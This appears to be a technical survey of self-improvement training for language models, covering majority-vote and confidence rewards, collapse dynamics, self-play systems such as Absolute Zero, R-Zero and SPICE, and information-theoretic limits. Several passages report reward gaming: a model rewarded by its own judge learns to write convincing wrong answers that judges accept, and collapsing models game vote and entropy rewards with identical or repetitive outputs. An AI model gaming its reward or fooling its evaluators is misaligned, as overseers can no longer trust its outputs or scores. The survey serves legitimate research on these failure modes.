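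The finding is more favorable to Kambhampati and colleagues. If a model can solve a problem without writing anything, a trace it writes for that problem may have little to do with the answer, as on Yu and colleagues' easier tasks. Traces may still affect the answer on problems the model can't yet solve without them. As models improve, they can solve more problems without a trace, so a measurement of the trace's causal importance in one model may not hold for its successor.

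Self-improvement methods such as STaR and Self-Refine work on the model's written reasoning. If the useful computation happens in the activations, these methods can still reward right answers, but the model can examine or correct less of the computation that produced its answers.

### What a new proof rules out

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when a given number of points are placed in a plane. For example, four points can form five such pairs if they make two equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős conjectured a limit on how fast the number of pairs can grow as points are added. In May 2026 The Decoder reported, in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the conjecture and that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

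The model can't have copied the solution, because nobody had one. This rules out the simplest form of the imitation thesis, in which a model succeeds only by reproducing answers to problems it has seen. A lucky guess is also implausible, because a proof, unlike an AIME answer, consists of its steps. The mathematicians checked those steps, and the argument is logically sound however the model produced it.

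The model probably recombined techniques from its training text, as mathematicians do. Shao and Cheng list new combinations of known concepts and rules as the first mark of true reasoning, so by their definition this recombination is partial evidence of reasoning. Zhao and colleagues' version of the objection is harder to refute. They could say that the proof was close enough to the training data for the model to reach it, and they acknowledge that nobody can measure that distance for commercial models whose training data is secret. But unless someone specifies in advance which problems are too far away, this explanation can account for any success or failure.

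The proof does little to weaken the claim about traces, because the mathematicians verified only the finished argument, which is the model's answer, and not the text the model wrote before it. That text could have been a careful search or pages of false starts with little bearing on the result, and the swapped mazes show that we can't tell which from a correct answer. One success also doesn't show how reliably the model can solve such problems. It might fail on most problems of similar difficulty, or on an easier one in an unfamiliar form, and Shao and Cheng's demand for robust generalisation concerns those cases.

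## Models rewarded by their own votes and confidence

Nine mathematicians had to check the unit distance proof, and R1-Zero's rewards depended on answers that people had collected beforehand. Such checks get harder to supply as models attempt harder problems, and unsolved problems have no answer key. The 2022 STaR paper suggested that a majority vote among a model's own answers might replace the key. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a training method, called test-time reinforcement learning because the model trains on a test's questions, without their answers, before it takes the test.

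### One step of training

For each question, TTRL goes through four steps:

1. The model writes 64 responses.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each response and takes the most common one as the label.
3. The program keeps 32 of the responses, and gives a reward of 1 to those that match the label and 0 to the rest.
4. GRPO makes the rewarded responses more likely and the others less likely.

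Suppose 40 of 64 responses to the problem about Beth's cookies end in 6 and the other 24 end in various wrong answers. The label is then 6. If 20 of the 32 responses in the training sample match it, each of those gets an advantage of +0.77 and each of the others gets −1.29. The advantages would be the same if the 40 responses had ended in 4.5, because no step uses the true answer. The model votes again whenever it returns to the question, so the label can change during training.

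The table shows accuracy before and after training on each test. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking mode off | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |

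Training on one test also raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores on the others. On MATH-500, the model improved almost as fast as when Zuo and colleagues trained it on the same questions with the true answers.

The trained model's single answers were also more accurate than a vote over 64 answers from the starting model. This is surprising because one would expect training on votes to only make the model give its most common answer more often, which would limit its accuracy to that of the starting model's vote.

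Some of the gain probably came from learning to finish an answer properly. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 36.3% of the medium ones. Training on the easiest problems raised its score on them to 71.2% and made its responses 73% shorter. Because the model had done worse on the easiest problems than on medium ones, and had written long responses to them, it was probably failing for reasons other than the maths. Random rewards can also raise some Qwen models' scores, so the Llama results are better evidence that the votes themselves helped.

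*Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that the gains depend on how well a model already suits the task. TTRL raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 40.8% to 62.1% on one task, but only from 1.5% to 1.8% on another.

### Wrong labels and correct rewards

At the start of training on AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's vote gave the right answer to only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". The model's answers were so varied that the most common one made up only 16.6% of the total. When that answer was wrong, most of the others were wrong too, and because they didn't match it, they correctly received a reward of 0.

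The 92% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. If a model solves 12.9% of the problems, a program that gave every response a reward of 0 would be right about 87% of the time, and the model would learn nothing from it. The errors also affect the responses that matter most, because a wrong label rewards the model's most common mistake and gives 0 to every right answer.

### Confidence as a reward

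A vote works only if a program can tell when two answers are the same, which is easy for numbers and hard for essays. Confidence rewards avoid this problem by using the probabilities the model assigns to its own text. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares several versions. *Self-certainty* measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from all being equal. An *entropy* reward is higher when the probabilities are concentrated on a few tokens. A third version rewards the probability of the whole response, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

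All of these rewards rest on the assumption that a model is more often right when it is confident or consistent.

### How self-judgment can help

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much a model can gain from judging its own answers. Their generation-verification gap is

gap = *J*(answers after selection) − *J*(all answers)

where *J* is the average score and the model does the selecting. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 answers right. It keeps the 50 that it rates most highly, and 40 of those are right. Accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, so the gap is 20 points. If the model then trains on the 50 answers and learns to match their quality, its own accuracy will rise to about 80%. Majority voting is another way of selecting answers, so it too can help only when the selected answers are better than average.

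The size of the gap depends on the task. On trivia questions it was below one point for all the Qwen-2 models tested, presumably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't recognise the right answer either. The model also has to be capable enough to check answers. Checking a sudoku grid is much easier than completing one, but Qwen-2 models with up to 7 billion parameters had no useful gap on 4 × 4 puzzles, while the 72-billion-parameter version solved 8.8% of them and had a gap of 17 points.

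The gap also fell almost to zero within two or three rounds when Song and colleagues repeated the process on GSM8K. It fell at about the same rate for models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. Pass@*k* rose for small *k* and fell for large *k*, the same pattern Yue and colleagues found in models trained with an answer key.

It may seem impossible for a model to improve this way at all, since processing its own output can't create information that the model lacked. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, argue that training can still make hidden knowledge easier to use. A model can quickly calculate the probability of any given response, but finding the most probable of all possible responses can take an impractical amount of computation. They define sharpening as training that moves a model towards the responses with the highest "self-reward", a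 measure of certainty that comes from the model alone:

π̂(*x*) ≈ arg max over *y* of *r*_self(*y* | *x*)

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is a possible response and π̂ is the sharpened model. In Wang and Zhou's problem about the glasses, for example, successful sharpening would make PaLM 2 immediately give its most confident reply, which was correct. Sharpening improves accuracy only when the model's most confident responses are also the best ones.

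### A 60% favourite

He and colleagues, who include several of TTRL's developers, calculated what sharpening does to one question when the reward is a majority vote. In their calculation, training maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the previous version of the model. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, which measures the difference between the two versions' probabilities. For a fixed reward *r*, the best new model is

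π_new(*y* | *x*) = π_old(*y* | *x*) × exp(*r*(*y*) / β) / *Z*

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since *r* is 1 for the majority answer and 0 for every other answer, the update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β).

With β = 1, this factor is about 2.72. An answer with a probability of 60% has odds of 1.5 to 1. One update raises the odds to 4.1 to 1, a probability of 80%, and a second raises them to 11.1 to 1, or 92%. Accuracy on the question rises in the same way if this answer is right, but falls from 40% to 20% and then to 8% if it is wrong and all the other responses were right.

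An actual training step moves the model only part of the way. The calculation also assumes that each update starts from the latest version of the model and that the model's most common answer never changes. Under similar assumptions, He and colleagues prove that the model eventually gives its first majority answer every time.

Sampling more responses for a majority vote doesn't help when the model's most likely answer is wrong. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two reasons for a wrong label: the model's most likely answer may be wrong, or it may be right but lose the vote by chance. If a model picks the right one of two possible answers 60% of the time, a vote over 5 responses is right 68% of the time, and a vote over 65 is right about 95% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the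 time, the same votes are right 32% and about 5% of the time.

Sampling more responses reduces errors caused by chance, but if the model tends to prefer a wrong answer, it also makes that answer look more certain. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody can generally detect such a preference without outside information, so their method tries only to limit the effect of chance. The method in *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer as a label only when agreement meets strict criteria. This should remove many doubtful labels, but a mistake the model makes consistently would still pass.

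### Early gains and later collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of maths problems, using majority votes as the reward, and tested it on other problems. With two of the sets, its best scores roughly matched those from training with true answers. With the third, DAPO, a set of about 17,400 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed as the reward from the votes jumped.

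The collapsed model wrote almost random text and then gave nearly the same final answer to every question. This is ideal for earning the reward, because identical answers always agree. The model also collapsed on one of the other sets when trained for longer.

He et al. tried to prevent collapse by adjusting the training settings. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on DAPO with majority votes and four confidence rewards. Nearly every setting eventually lowered accuracy, and even the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Accuracy declined gradually with majority voting and self-certainty. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made responses too short, since each extra token lowers that probability. The entropy rewards led the model to repeat text, because repeated text is easy to predict.

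The starting model strongly affected when collapse came. With majority voting, the rewards for a Llama 3.1 8B base model became useless by step 40, while those for a small Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 stayed more than 80% accurate throughout. Across seven models, those that collapsed later also tended to gain more from ordinary training with true answers. He et al. therefore propose using the time to collapse as a low-compute test of which model to train. They say the test needs no true answers, but they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of the rewards match those an answer key would give, so a developer without a key would need another way to detect it.

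In runs of 600 steps, the model remained stable when trained on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed when trained on 512 or more. He and colleagues suggest that a model can memorise its answers to a few problems without changing how it handles other problems. This may be why TTRL worked on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems.

Even training on 32 problems where nearly all the votes were wrong improved scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. The calculation for a single question can't explain this, because it predicts only that the model becomes surer of its mistakes. This happened when He and colleagues trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using an entropy reward. In 22 cases the model became more confident without its main answer changing between right and wrong. Two wrong answers became right, and one right answer became wrong. But when they trained it separately on each of six problems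 where the reward mostly favoured wrong answers, its answers to two problems outside the training set changed from wrong to right, so training on one problem evidently affected others.

Average accuracy can hide many gains and losses on individual problems. *Phantom Gains* (2026) reports three rounds of fine-tuning on majority-vote answers. On problems within a chosen range of difficulty, accuracy rose from 55.0% to 60.5% after two rounds, then slipped to 59.0% after the third. Between the second and third rounds, the number of problems learned since the start rose from 119 to 145, while the number lost rose from 59 to 88. Some of these changes would occur by chance. A model trained with STaR had learned 149 problems and lost 106 by the same point, so such losses are not unique to training on votes.

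### Wrong votes in a large batch

Reinforcement learning normally adds up the changes from a batch of problems and applies the total to the parameters they share. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue that this is why training on wrong votes can work. With batches of 64 to 128 problems, they found that a problem's own contribution made up less than 1% of the change in the model's response to it. A wrong label on one problem therefore does little harm unless the errors on many problems push the model in the same direction.

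Suppose 100 problems each push the model one unit in a useful direction, and wrong labels on 30 of them each add an error of one unit. If the errors point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, leaving a total error of about √30, or 5.5 units, against a useful push of 100. If they all point the same way, they add up to 30. Doubling the number of problems doubles both the useful push and the shared error, but increases the total from unrelated errors by only about 40%.

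Wilson and colleagues measured this in real models by calculating the updates that votes and true answers would produce from the same responses. They compared the two updates using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when both point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. Updates from different sets of problems differ even when both use true answers, so they corrected for this variation. For all five models, from the Qwen and Llama families, the corrected cosine was 1 within the margin of error. In one batch, the votes on 76 problems were wrong, but the combined update still made right answers more likely on 82% of them.

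They then introduced errors into the true rewards to see which kinds changed the update. The results below are for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. A cosine slightly above 1 results from sampling error.

| Reward | Responses with a wrong reward | Cosine with the true-answer update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| True rewards with random errors | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| True rewards with errors that depend on response length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
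| True rewards with more errors of this kind | 31.4% | −0.129 |

Random errors left the update's direction intact, but the same number of length-based errors nearly destroyed it. With more length-based errors, the update pointed slightly away from the right direction. A self-certainty reward had a cosine of 0.902 because it favours confident responses on every problem, whether or not they are right.

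The calculation about the 60% favourite assumes that each problem's own label controls what the model learns about it. That holds when a model trains on one problem at a time, but these results show that it fails in a large batch, where learning from other problems can overturn a wrong favourite. Wilson and colleagues saw this happen on the hardest MATH-500 problems, almost none of which were in the training set. Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was initially wrong on 66 of the 134 problems. After 20 steps of training on votes, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as repeated sampling alone would produce. The same process could explain how TTRL surpassed the starting model's vote.

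Training on true answers still gave better results. Voting over 64 responses scored 74.7% on MATH-500 at the start. By step 20, it scored 77.2% after training on votes and 84.5% after training on true answers. Training on votes improved single-answer accuracy by 23.7 points, close to the 26.2 points gained with true answers, but it improved the 64-response vote only about a quarter as much. Doubling the number of problems per batch didn't close the gap. Over the nine steps Wilson and colleagues examined, the errors built up slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

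The cancellation fails when a model makes the same mistake on many problems. For example, a model that often treats "dozen" as ten would vote for related wrong answers on many word problems, and training would strengthen the habit. Wilson and colleagues expect similar trouble with common misconceptions and with problems the model revisits many times. Their training results cover one Qwen model and stop at step 20, long before Shafayat and colleagues saw accuracy collapse. The results therefore show why votes can work early in training, but not that votes keep working.

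### How a shared habit can take over

A small shared error could grow over a longer run. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, uses a simplified mathematical model to explain how, and why the danger increases with the number of problems. Each of *N* problems has two possible answers. The model's preference on problem *i*, expressed as log-odds, is

*z*ᵢ = *u*ᵢ + λ*v*

where *u*ᵢ affects only that problem, *v* affects all of them, and λ is the strength of the shared effect. In a language model, *v* could be a preference for a certain number or for short answers.

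Each problem supplies only 1/*N* of the training signal, so *u*ᵢ changes more slowly when there are more problems. The shared part *v* receives the signal from all of them and doesn't slow down. While the model is unsure, with less than about 79% probability on its favourite answers, a small push common to all the problems grows. Once the model is surer than that, the push fades. Adding problems keeps the model unsure for longer and gives the shared habit more time to grow. Collapse becomes likely above roughly

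*N*_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ²*G*)

problems, where δ is the size of the first random push and *G* is larger for models that start out less confident. Doubling λ cuts this number to about a quarter.

In simulations with λ = 0.1 and a starting confidence of 62%, the threshold was about 536 problems. Above it, the model ended up giving the same answer to every problem, and accuracy fell from 80% to 50% while the reward rose to almost 100%. The threshold is close to the one He and colleagues found, but the match means little because the threshold depends on the choice of λ.

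Ding also trained a small neural network to judge which of two groups of three digits had the larger sum. One version could not shift all its answers in the same direction, because swapping the two groups always reversed its answer. This version never collapsed, but it did once Ding added a shared bias. This is good evidence that a shared direction caused the collapse in this network.

Accuracy still fell to chance when the network was prevented from giving identical answers. A bonus for using both answers equally often kept them balanced, but they came to follow a pattern unrelated to the sums. Ding's predictions of which runs would collapse were right 71% of the time, no better than predicting collapse in every case. Ding did not test pretrained language models, and Wilson and colleagues did not follow one to collapse, so the link between small early errors and later collapse in these models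 is still a hypothesis.

### When the model is its own judge

A developer can also ask the model to judge each answer instead of holding a vote. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), the source of the self-play result in Chen and colleagues' audit, found that a model's own judge accepted more of its answers after training, although accuracy stayed at about 20%. When the researchers used the same data and algorithm but rewarded matches with the true answers, accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge became no more lenient. Rewarding the judge's approval had therefore caused the inflated ratings.

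The model had learned to write wrong answers that other judges also accepted. Acceptance rose from 48% to 57% with a Llama judge and from 76% to 92% with a Gemma judge. A judge from the model's own family, with 3.5 times as many parameters, still accepted 77% of the wrong answers. The problem was much smaller when the model wrote out its reasoning. Its accuracy then started at 76% to 88%, and the judge's acceptance rate exceeded the model's accuracy by only 9 to 13 points.

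Self-judgment worked better on the Countdown number game, where checking an answer takes only simple arithmetic. He and colleagues trained two small Qwen base models on 4,000 of these puzzles. The judgments became less accurate around step 200, as the models began to exploit the judge, but then recovered, and the share of puzzles solved kept rising. Both models did better with this reward than with an entropy reward. An instruction-tuned version of the smaller model went from solving just over 60% of the puzzles to more than 80%.

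He and colleagues call this an external reward, because the rules of arithmetic determine whether an answer is right, however confident the model is. They consider such rewards a more promising way to train models over long periods, especially when a compiler or proof checker does the checking. The Countdown results are preliminary, though, and the base model's success as a judge still depended on human wording, since it succeeded with only one of the two judging prompts that the researchers tried.

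### Human inputs without an answer key

TTRL removes the answer key from training, but people still choose the voting rule, the program that extracts the answers and the learning algorithm. They also supply the problems, although in systems such as R-Zero a model writes them. The competition problems in TTRL's tests suit voting because people wrote each one to have a single short, definite answer.

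People may also have to decide when training should stop. They can't use the reward to decide, since it keeps rising as accuracy falls. Shafayat and colleagues recommend testing the model on a small set of problems with known answers and keeping the version that scores best, so the method still needs a small answer key.

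## Models that set their own problems

In 2025 several teams went further than TTRL by having the model write its own problems. One role or copy of the model sets the problems and another solves them. Researchers call this self-play, the term also used for how the program AlphaZero mastered Go by playing against itself. It works only if the problems are hard enough to learn from and the system has some way to tell which answers are right.

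### Absolute Zero: answers from a Python interpreter

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, get their answers by running code. Their system uses one model as both proposer and solver. Each problem comes from a short Python program, an input, and the output that the program produces. The solver has to supply whichever part is missing:

- *Deduction* gives the program and the input and asks for the output.
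- *Abduction* gives the program and the output and asks for an input that would produce it.
- *Induction* gives several pairs of inputs and outputs, with a short description, and asks for the program.

For a program that doubles a number and adds 3, a deduction problem would be to find the output for 5, and an abduction problem would be to find the input that gives 13. An induction problem would be to write the program from input-output pairs such as 5 and 13, or 1 and 5, and the solver's program would then be tested on pairs the solver hadn't seen.

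For the first two kinds of task, the proposer writes only a program and an input. Python runs the program on the input to get the right answer, so the proposer doesn't have to supply it. The system throws out programs that crash, use forbidden packages, or give different results when run twice. Python also checks the solver's answers. In abduction, it accepts any input that produces the right output, since several may.

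The proposer's reward is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, but it is zero for problems the solver always or never solves. If the solver makes eight attempts, the reward is 0.5 for a problem it solves four times and 0.875 for one it solves once. The reward is therefore highest for the hardest problems that the solver can still occasionally get right, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

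The table compares average scores on code and maths benchmarks. Open-Reasoner-Zero is an ordinary reinforcement learning project that used 57,000 curated maths problems.

| Starting model | Training | Code | Maths | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 52.0% | 27.5% | 39.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Absolute Zero | 55.2% | 38.4% | 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | 55.6% | 41.6% | 48.6% |
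| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | None | 56.6% | 23.9% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Absolute Zero | 61.6% | 39.1% | 50.4% |

The Absolute Zero model practised only on code, yet its maths scores rose by 11 to 15 points. In the paper's main result, the coder version beat the best model trained on curated problems by 1.8 points, but the two started from different versions of Qwen. When both methods started from the same model, training on curated problems did better by 1.8 points. Coming that close without any curated problems is still a strong result. The gains were smaller on Llama 3.1 8B, where Absolute Zero added 3.2 points and a method that used human problems added 4.5.

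Learning to set better problems accounted for little of the improvement. When the researchers trained only the solver, the first model in the table still reached 45.4%. It scored 43.8% when the proposer couldn't see earlier problems and so couldn't make new ones different from them, and 43.3% when the model practised only deduction.

### R-Zero: answers from a vote

A Python interpreter can't settle a maths problem written in words. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use a majority vote instead. They start with two copies of a base model, a Challenger that writes maths questions and a Solver that answers each one ten times. As in TTRL, the most common answer becomes the label. If *p* is the share of answers that match it, the Challenger's reward is

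1 − 2|*p* − ½|

When five of the ten answers agree, *p* is ½ and the reward is 1. When nine agree, the reward is 1 − 2 × 0.4, or 0.2, and when all ten agree it is 0. A penalty then lowers the reward for questions that resemble others in the same batch. If near-copies of a question make up a tenth of the batch, each loses 0.1.

After training on this reward, the Challenger writes 8,000 questions. The system keeps those on which three to seven of the Solver's answers agree, trains the Solver to match the labels, and then starts the next round.

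An ambiguous question can split the Solver's answers as evenly as a hard one and earn the Challenger the same reward. The reward also favours questions on which the vote is less reliable, because an answer with five votes out of ten is more likely to be wrong than one with nine. Discarding questions with fewer than three matching answers removes only some of the bad ones.

Most of the improvement came in the first round. These are average scores on maths benchmarks:

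| Starting model | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 16.8% | 27.4% | 27.2% | 25.1% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 32.7% | 39.2% | 39.2% | 37.0% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6% | 48.1% | 48.4% | 49.1% | 46.5% |

The *R-Zero* project page also reports scores for an 8-billion-parameter model, which rose from 49.2% to 53.4% after one round, 53.8% after two and 54.7% after three. Training the Challenger mattered more in R-Zero than training the proposer did in Absolute Zero. The 4-billion-parameter model reached 44.4% with questions from an untrained Challenger, compared with 48.1% after one full round.

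Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) report in *SPICE* that the share of correct labels in R-Zero fell from 79% to 63% as the questions got harder. Wilson and colleagues' work on voting suggests that a model can tolerate many wrong labels if the mistakes are unrelated. That may be less likely when the same base model writes the questions and votes on the answers, since one misunderstanding could affect both.

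### Starting from a topic

In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) give a model a single prompt that names a topic, such as three-digit arithmetic. The model acts as both a proposer, which writes questions on the topic, and a solver, which answers each question four times. The proposer earns a reward of 1 unless the answers all agree or all differ. For programming, the proposer also writes five tests, and the solver's reward is the share of tests that its program passes.

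Chen and colleagues ran two comparisons that help explain their gains. In one, they rewarded the solver only for putting its answer in the right format, and in the other, they left the proposer untrained.

| Test | Before training | Format reward only | Untrained proposer | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit multiplication | 79.1% | 82.6% | 93.4% | 94.8% |
| Linear equations | 44.0% | 55.3% | 56.3% | 60.0% |
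| Programming (Codeforces) | 32.0% | Not tested | 34.3% | 39.1% |

On linear equations, the format reward alone produced 11 of the 16 points. The multiplication result is more convincing, since format explains little of it. All the scores for trained models are somewhat inflated, because each one averages the best test scores reached at any point in three runs.

One of the paper's examples shows how a vote could go wrong. By step 20, the model had progressed from simple sums to 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. The published solution calculates 384 ÷ 104 as about 3.69, drops the fraction, and gets 235 instead of about 235.7. If most of the other answers dropped it too, the vote would have rewarded the mistake. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't correct an error the model makes consistently.

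### What "zero data" leaves out

Absolute Zero and R-Zero both have "zero data" in their titles. The phrase means that people add no problems or answers after pretraining. They still supply a good deal else:

| Human input | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | Self-Questioning Language Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Prompts for both roles and each kind of task | Prompts for setting and answering questions | A topic prompt with detailed requirements |
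| Problems | The model, in three formats that people designed | The model, within maths | The model, within the topic |
| Example reasoning | Pretraining text | Pretraining text | Pretraining text and instruction tuning |
| Scoring rule | Python, plus a formula for difficulty | A majority vote, plus a formula for difficulty | A majority vote or the model's own tests, plus a rule for difficulty |
| Control of search and stopping | The model ends each answer; people end the training | The same | The same |
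| Update rule | A reinforcement learning algorithm that people chose | The same | The same |

Absolute Zero also started with one example program, which returns whatever it is given. Zhao and colleagues say that the model could have started without it, and so trivial a program probably taught the model little. The pretrained model matters far more, because a model that can write varied Python programs on request has already learned from a great deal of human code. Python itself also reflects its designers' decisions about what each program means.

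The prompts also contain knowledge about what makes a good exercise. Under the algebra prompt in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, the model must write three diverse problems, each with at most two variables, integer coefficients and a unique rational solution, and then select the last. Chen and colleagues say they had to revise their prompts by hand, and that getting the model to write tests in a usable format was particularly tricky.

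By the test of functional autonomy, these models control the choice of problems, which people controlled in R1-Zero's training. Each new problem depends on what the solver can currently do, so nobody could have listed the problems beforehand. But people fixed the definition of a useful problem, and the model can't revise that definition if it stops working.

### Whether self-play goes beyond the base model

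A model that sets its own problems might find solutions that its base model never would. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, tested this by comparing Absolute Zero's coder models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, with their base models on pass@*k*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts. The self-play models did better with few attempts and the base models did better with many, as in Yue and colleagues' study of ordinary reinforcement learning, but here the base models' lead at large *k* was not statistically significant. Self-play may therefore preserve more of a model's range of solutions than ordinary reinforcement learning does. Chae and colleagues suggest this is because the problems are more varied.

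They also argue that self-play can't take a model beyond what its base model could already write. In their description, each update multiplies the probability of a solution by a weight *w*, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1:

π_new(*y* | *x*) = π_old(*y* | *x*) × *w*(*y*, *x*) / *Z*

If a solution *y* to problem *x* starts with a probability of zero, that probability stays at zero however often the model trains, even if the model chooses *x* itself.

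This limit alone rules out little, because hardly any text starts with a probability of exactly zero. Chae and colleagues extend the argument to very unlikely solutions by showing that one update can raise their total probability by no more than a certain factor, but such increases could still add up over many updates. The formula also treats each problem separately, whereas in a real network, practice on one problem can make a solution to another more likely, even if the model has never produced that solution.

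### SPICE: questions from documents

Liu and colleagues at Meta argue that self-play stalls because the model trains on its own factual mistakes and because the role that sets the questions has the same knowledge as the role that answers them. In SPICE, their method, a Challenger reads a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents and writes a question whose answer comes from the passage. The same model then has to answer without seeing the document. The Challenger's reward is highest when half the attempts succeed.

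One passage gives the sizes of the Sun and Moon and explains why they look equally large during an eclipse. Early in training, the Challenger used it to write a question whose answer was the Moon's diameter. Later it wrote a problem about an alien moon of the same size, 374,000 km from its planet, that exactly covers a star the size of the Sun. To find how far away the star was, the solver had to work out that the two distances are in the same ratio as the two diameters, which puts the star about 150 million km away.

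Liu and colleagues ran all the methods below on Qwen3-4B-Base and averaged the scores over 11 maths and general reasoning benchmarks.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 35.8% |
| R-Zero | 39.5% |
| Absolute Zero | 40.7% |
| Questions from a fixed, much larger Qwen model | 43.0% |
| SPICE | 44.9% |

In a separate comparison, SPICE reached 43.9% with documents and 40.7% without them. The run without documents still finished well above the starting model and did not lose its gains, although Liu and colleagues write that models without outside material inevitably plateau or collapse.

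The documents prompted varied questions, but their subject matter also affected what the model learned. With only mathematical web pages, it averaged 53.4% on maths and 29.8% on general reasoning, compared with 44.4% and 37.0% with only general documents.

Liu and colleagues also tested each role against a fixed version of the other. A Solver saved at step 200 answered 55% of the questions from the step-200 Challenger but only 35% of those from the final Challenger, so the questions had become harder. The Solver had also improved, since its final version answered 85% of the step-200 Challenger's questions. Harder questions aren't necessarily better for training, though. A swap test could check whether they are by having an early and a late Challenger each train a copy of the same Solver.

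The documents in SPICE don't verify answers the way Python does. SPICE checks the format of each question but not whether its answer follows from the passage, so a model that misreads a document will train on the misreading.

It is also unclear how difficult the questions should be. SPICE scored 40.7% with Absolute Zero's reward for the Challenger, 43.6% with R-Zero's and 44.9% with its own. The last two rewards are highest when the solver answers a question correctly half the time, so rewards of this kind seem better. But when Chae and colleagues tried a reward with the same peak in Absolute Zero, accuracy fell slightly.

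### Whether a closed loop can add information

The objection that a model can't gain information by processing its own output can be stated exactly. Let *W* be some fact about the world, *M* the model's parameters and *Y* the text that the model writes. If nothing else enters the loop, *Y* depends on *W* only through *M*. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, then says that

*I*(*W*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*W*; *M*)

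where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The text can't reveal more about the fact than the parameters already do. A model that has never come across the population of a certain village can write a thousand questions about the place, vote on the answers, and become very sure of a number. It won't know any more about the village.

As with sharpening, the reply is that this measure of information ignores how much computation it takes to work something out. The number 8,633 determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, but finding them takes work. The rules of Go likewise determine the best move in every position. AlphaZero became better than any human player without studying human games, because it learned some of what the rules imply through self-play. A theorem also follows from its axioms whether or not anyone has found the proof. Chae and colleagues cite AlphaProof, a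 Google DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by combining self-play, a pretrained language model and the proof checker Lean.

The reply holds when an answer follows from what the model already knows and something works it out correctly. Absolute Zero meets both conditions, because a program determines its output and Python computes it. R-Zero's questions mostly have answers that follow from mathematics, but it picks the answers by vote. The vote can be wrong, and the next round then builds on the error. The village's population doesn't follow from anything the model knows, so the model can only get it from a source such as SPICE's documents.

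### When the problems stop being new

Even with correct answers, a model may run out of new problems to learn from. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, propose a way to detect this. After each round, they train a separate model with only 160 million parameters on that round's questions and answers, then measure how well it predicts the next round's. If ℓ is the average negative log-probability per token under this small model, the *learnable information gain* of round *t* is

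*C*ₜ = ℓ(round *t*) − ℓ(round *t* − 1)

For example, if the small model averages 1.2 on the round it learned from and 1.5 on the new one, the gain is 0.3. If the model had learned the earlier round perfectly, *C*ₜ would equal the KL divergence between the two rounds plus the change in their entropy, or unpredictability. A value near zero suggests that the new round contains much the same material as the last.

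Wang and colleagues ran R-Zero for 15 rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base, far longer than its developers had. The gain reached zero in round 3. Accuracy on 500 held-out maths problems peaked one round later:

| Measure | Round 2 | Round 4 | Round 8 | Round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on one attempt | 41.6% | 43.0% | 38.3% | 28.9% |
| Solved at least once in eight attempts | 73.8% | 75.4% | 68.6% | 55.6% |
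| Different correct solutions per problem | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

All six methods studied showed the same rise, plateau and decline. The run can't separate the effects of stale problems and wrong labels, since R-Zero has both.

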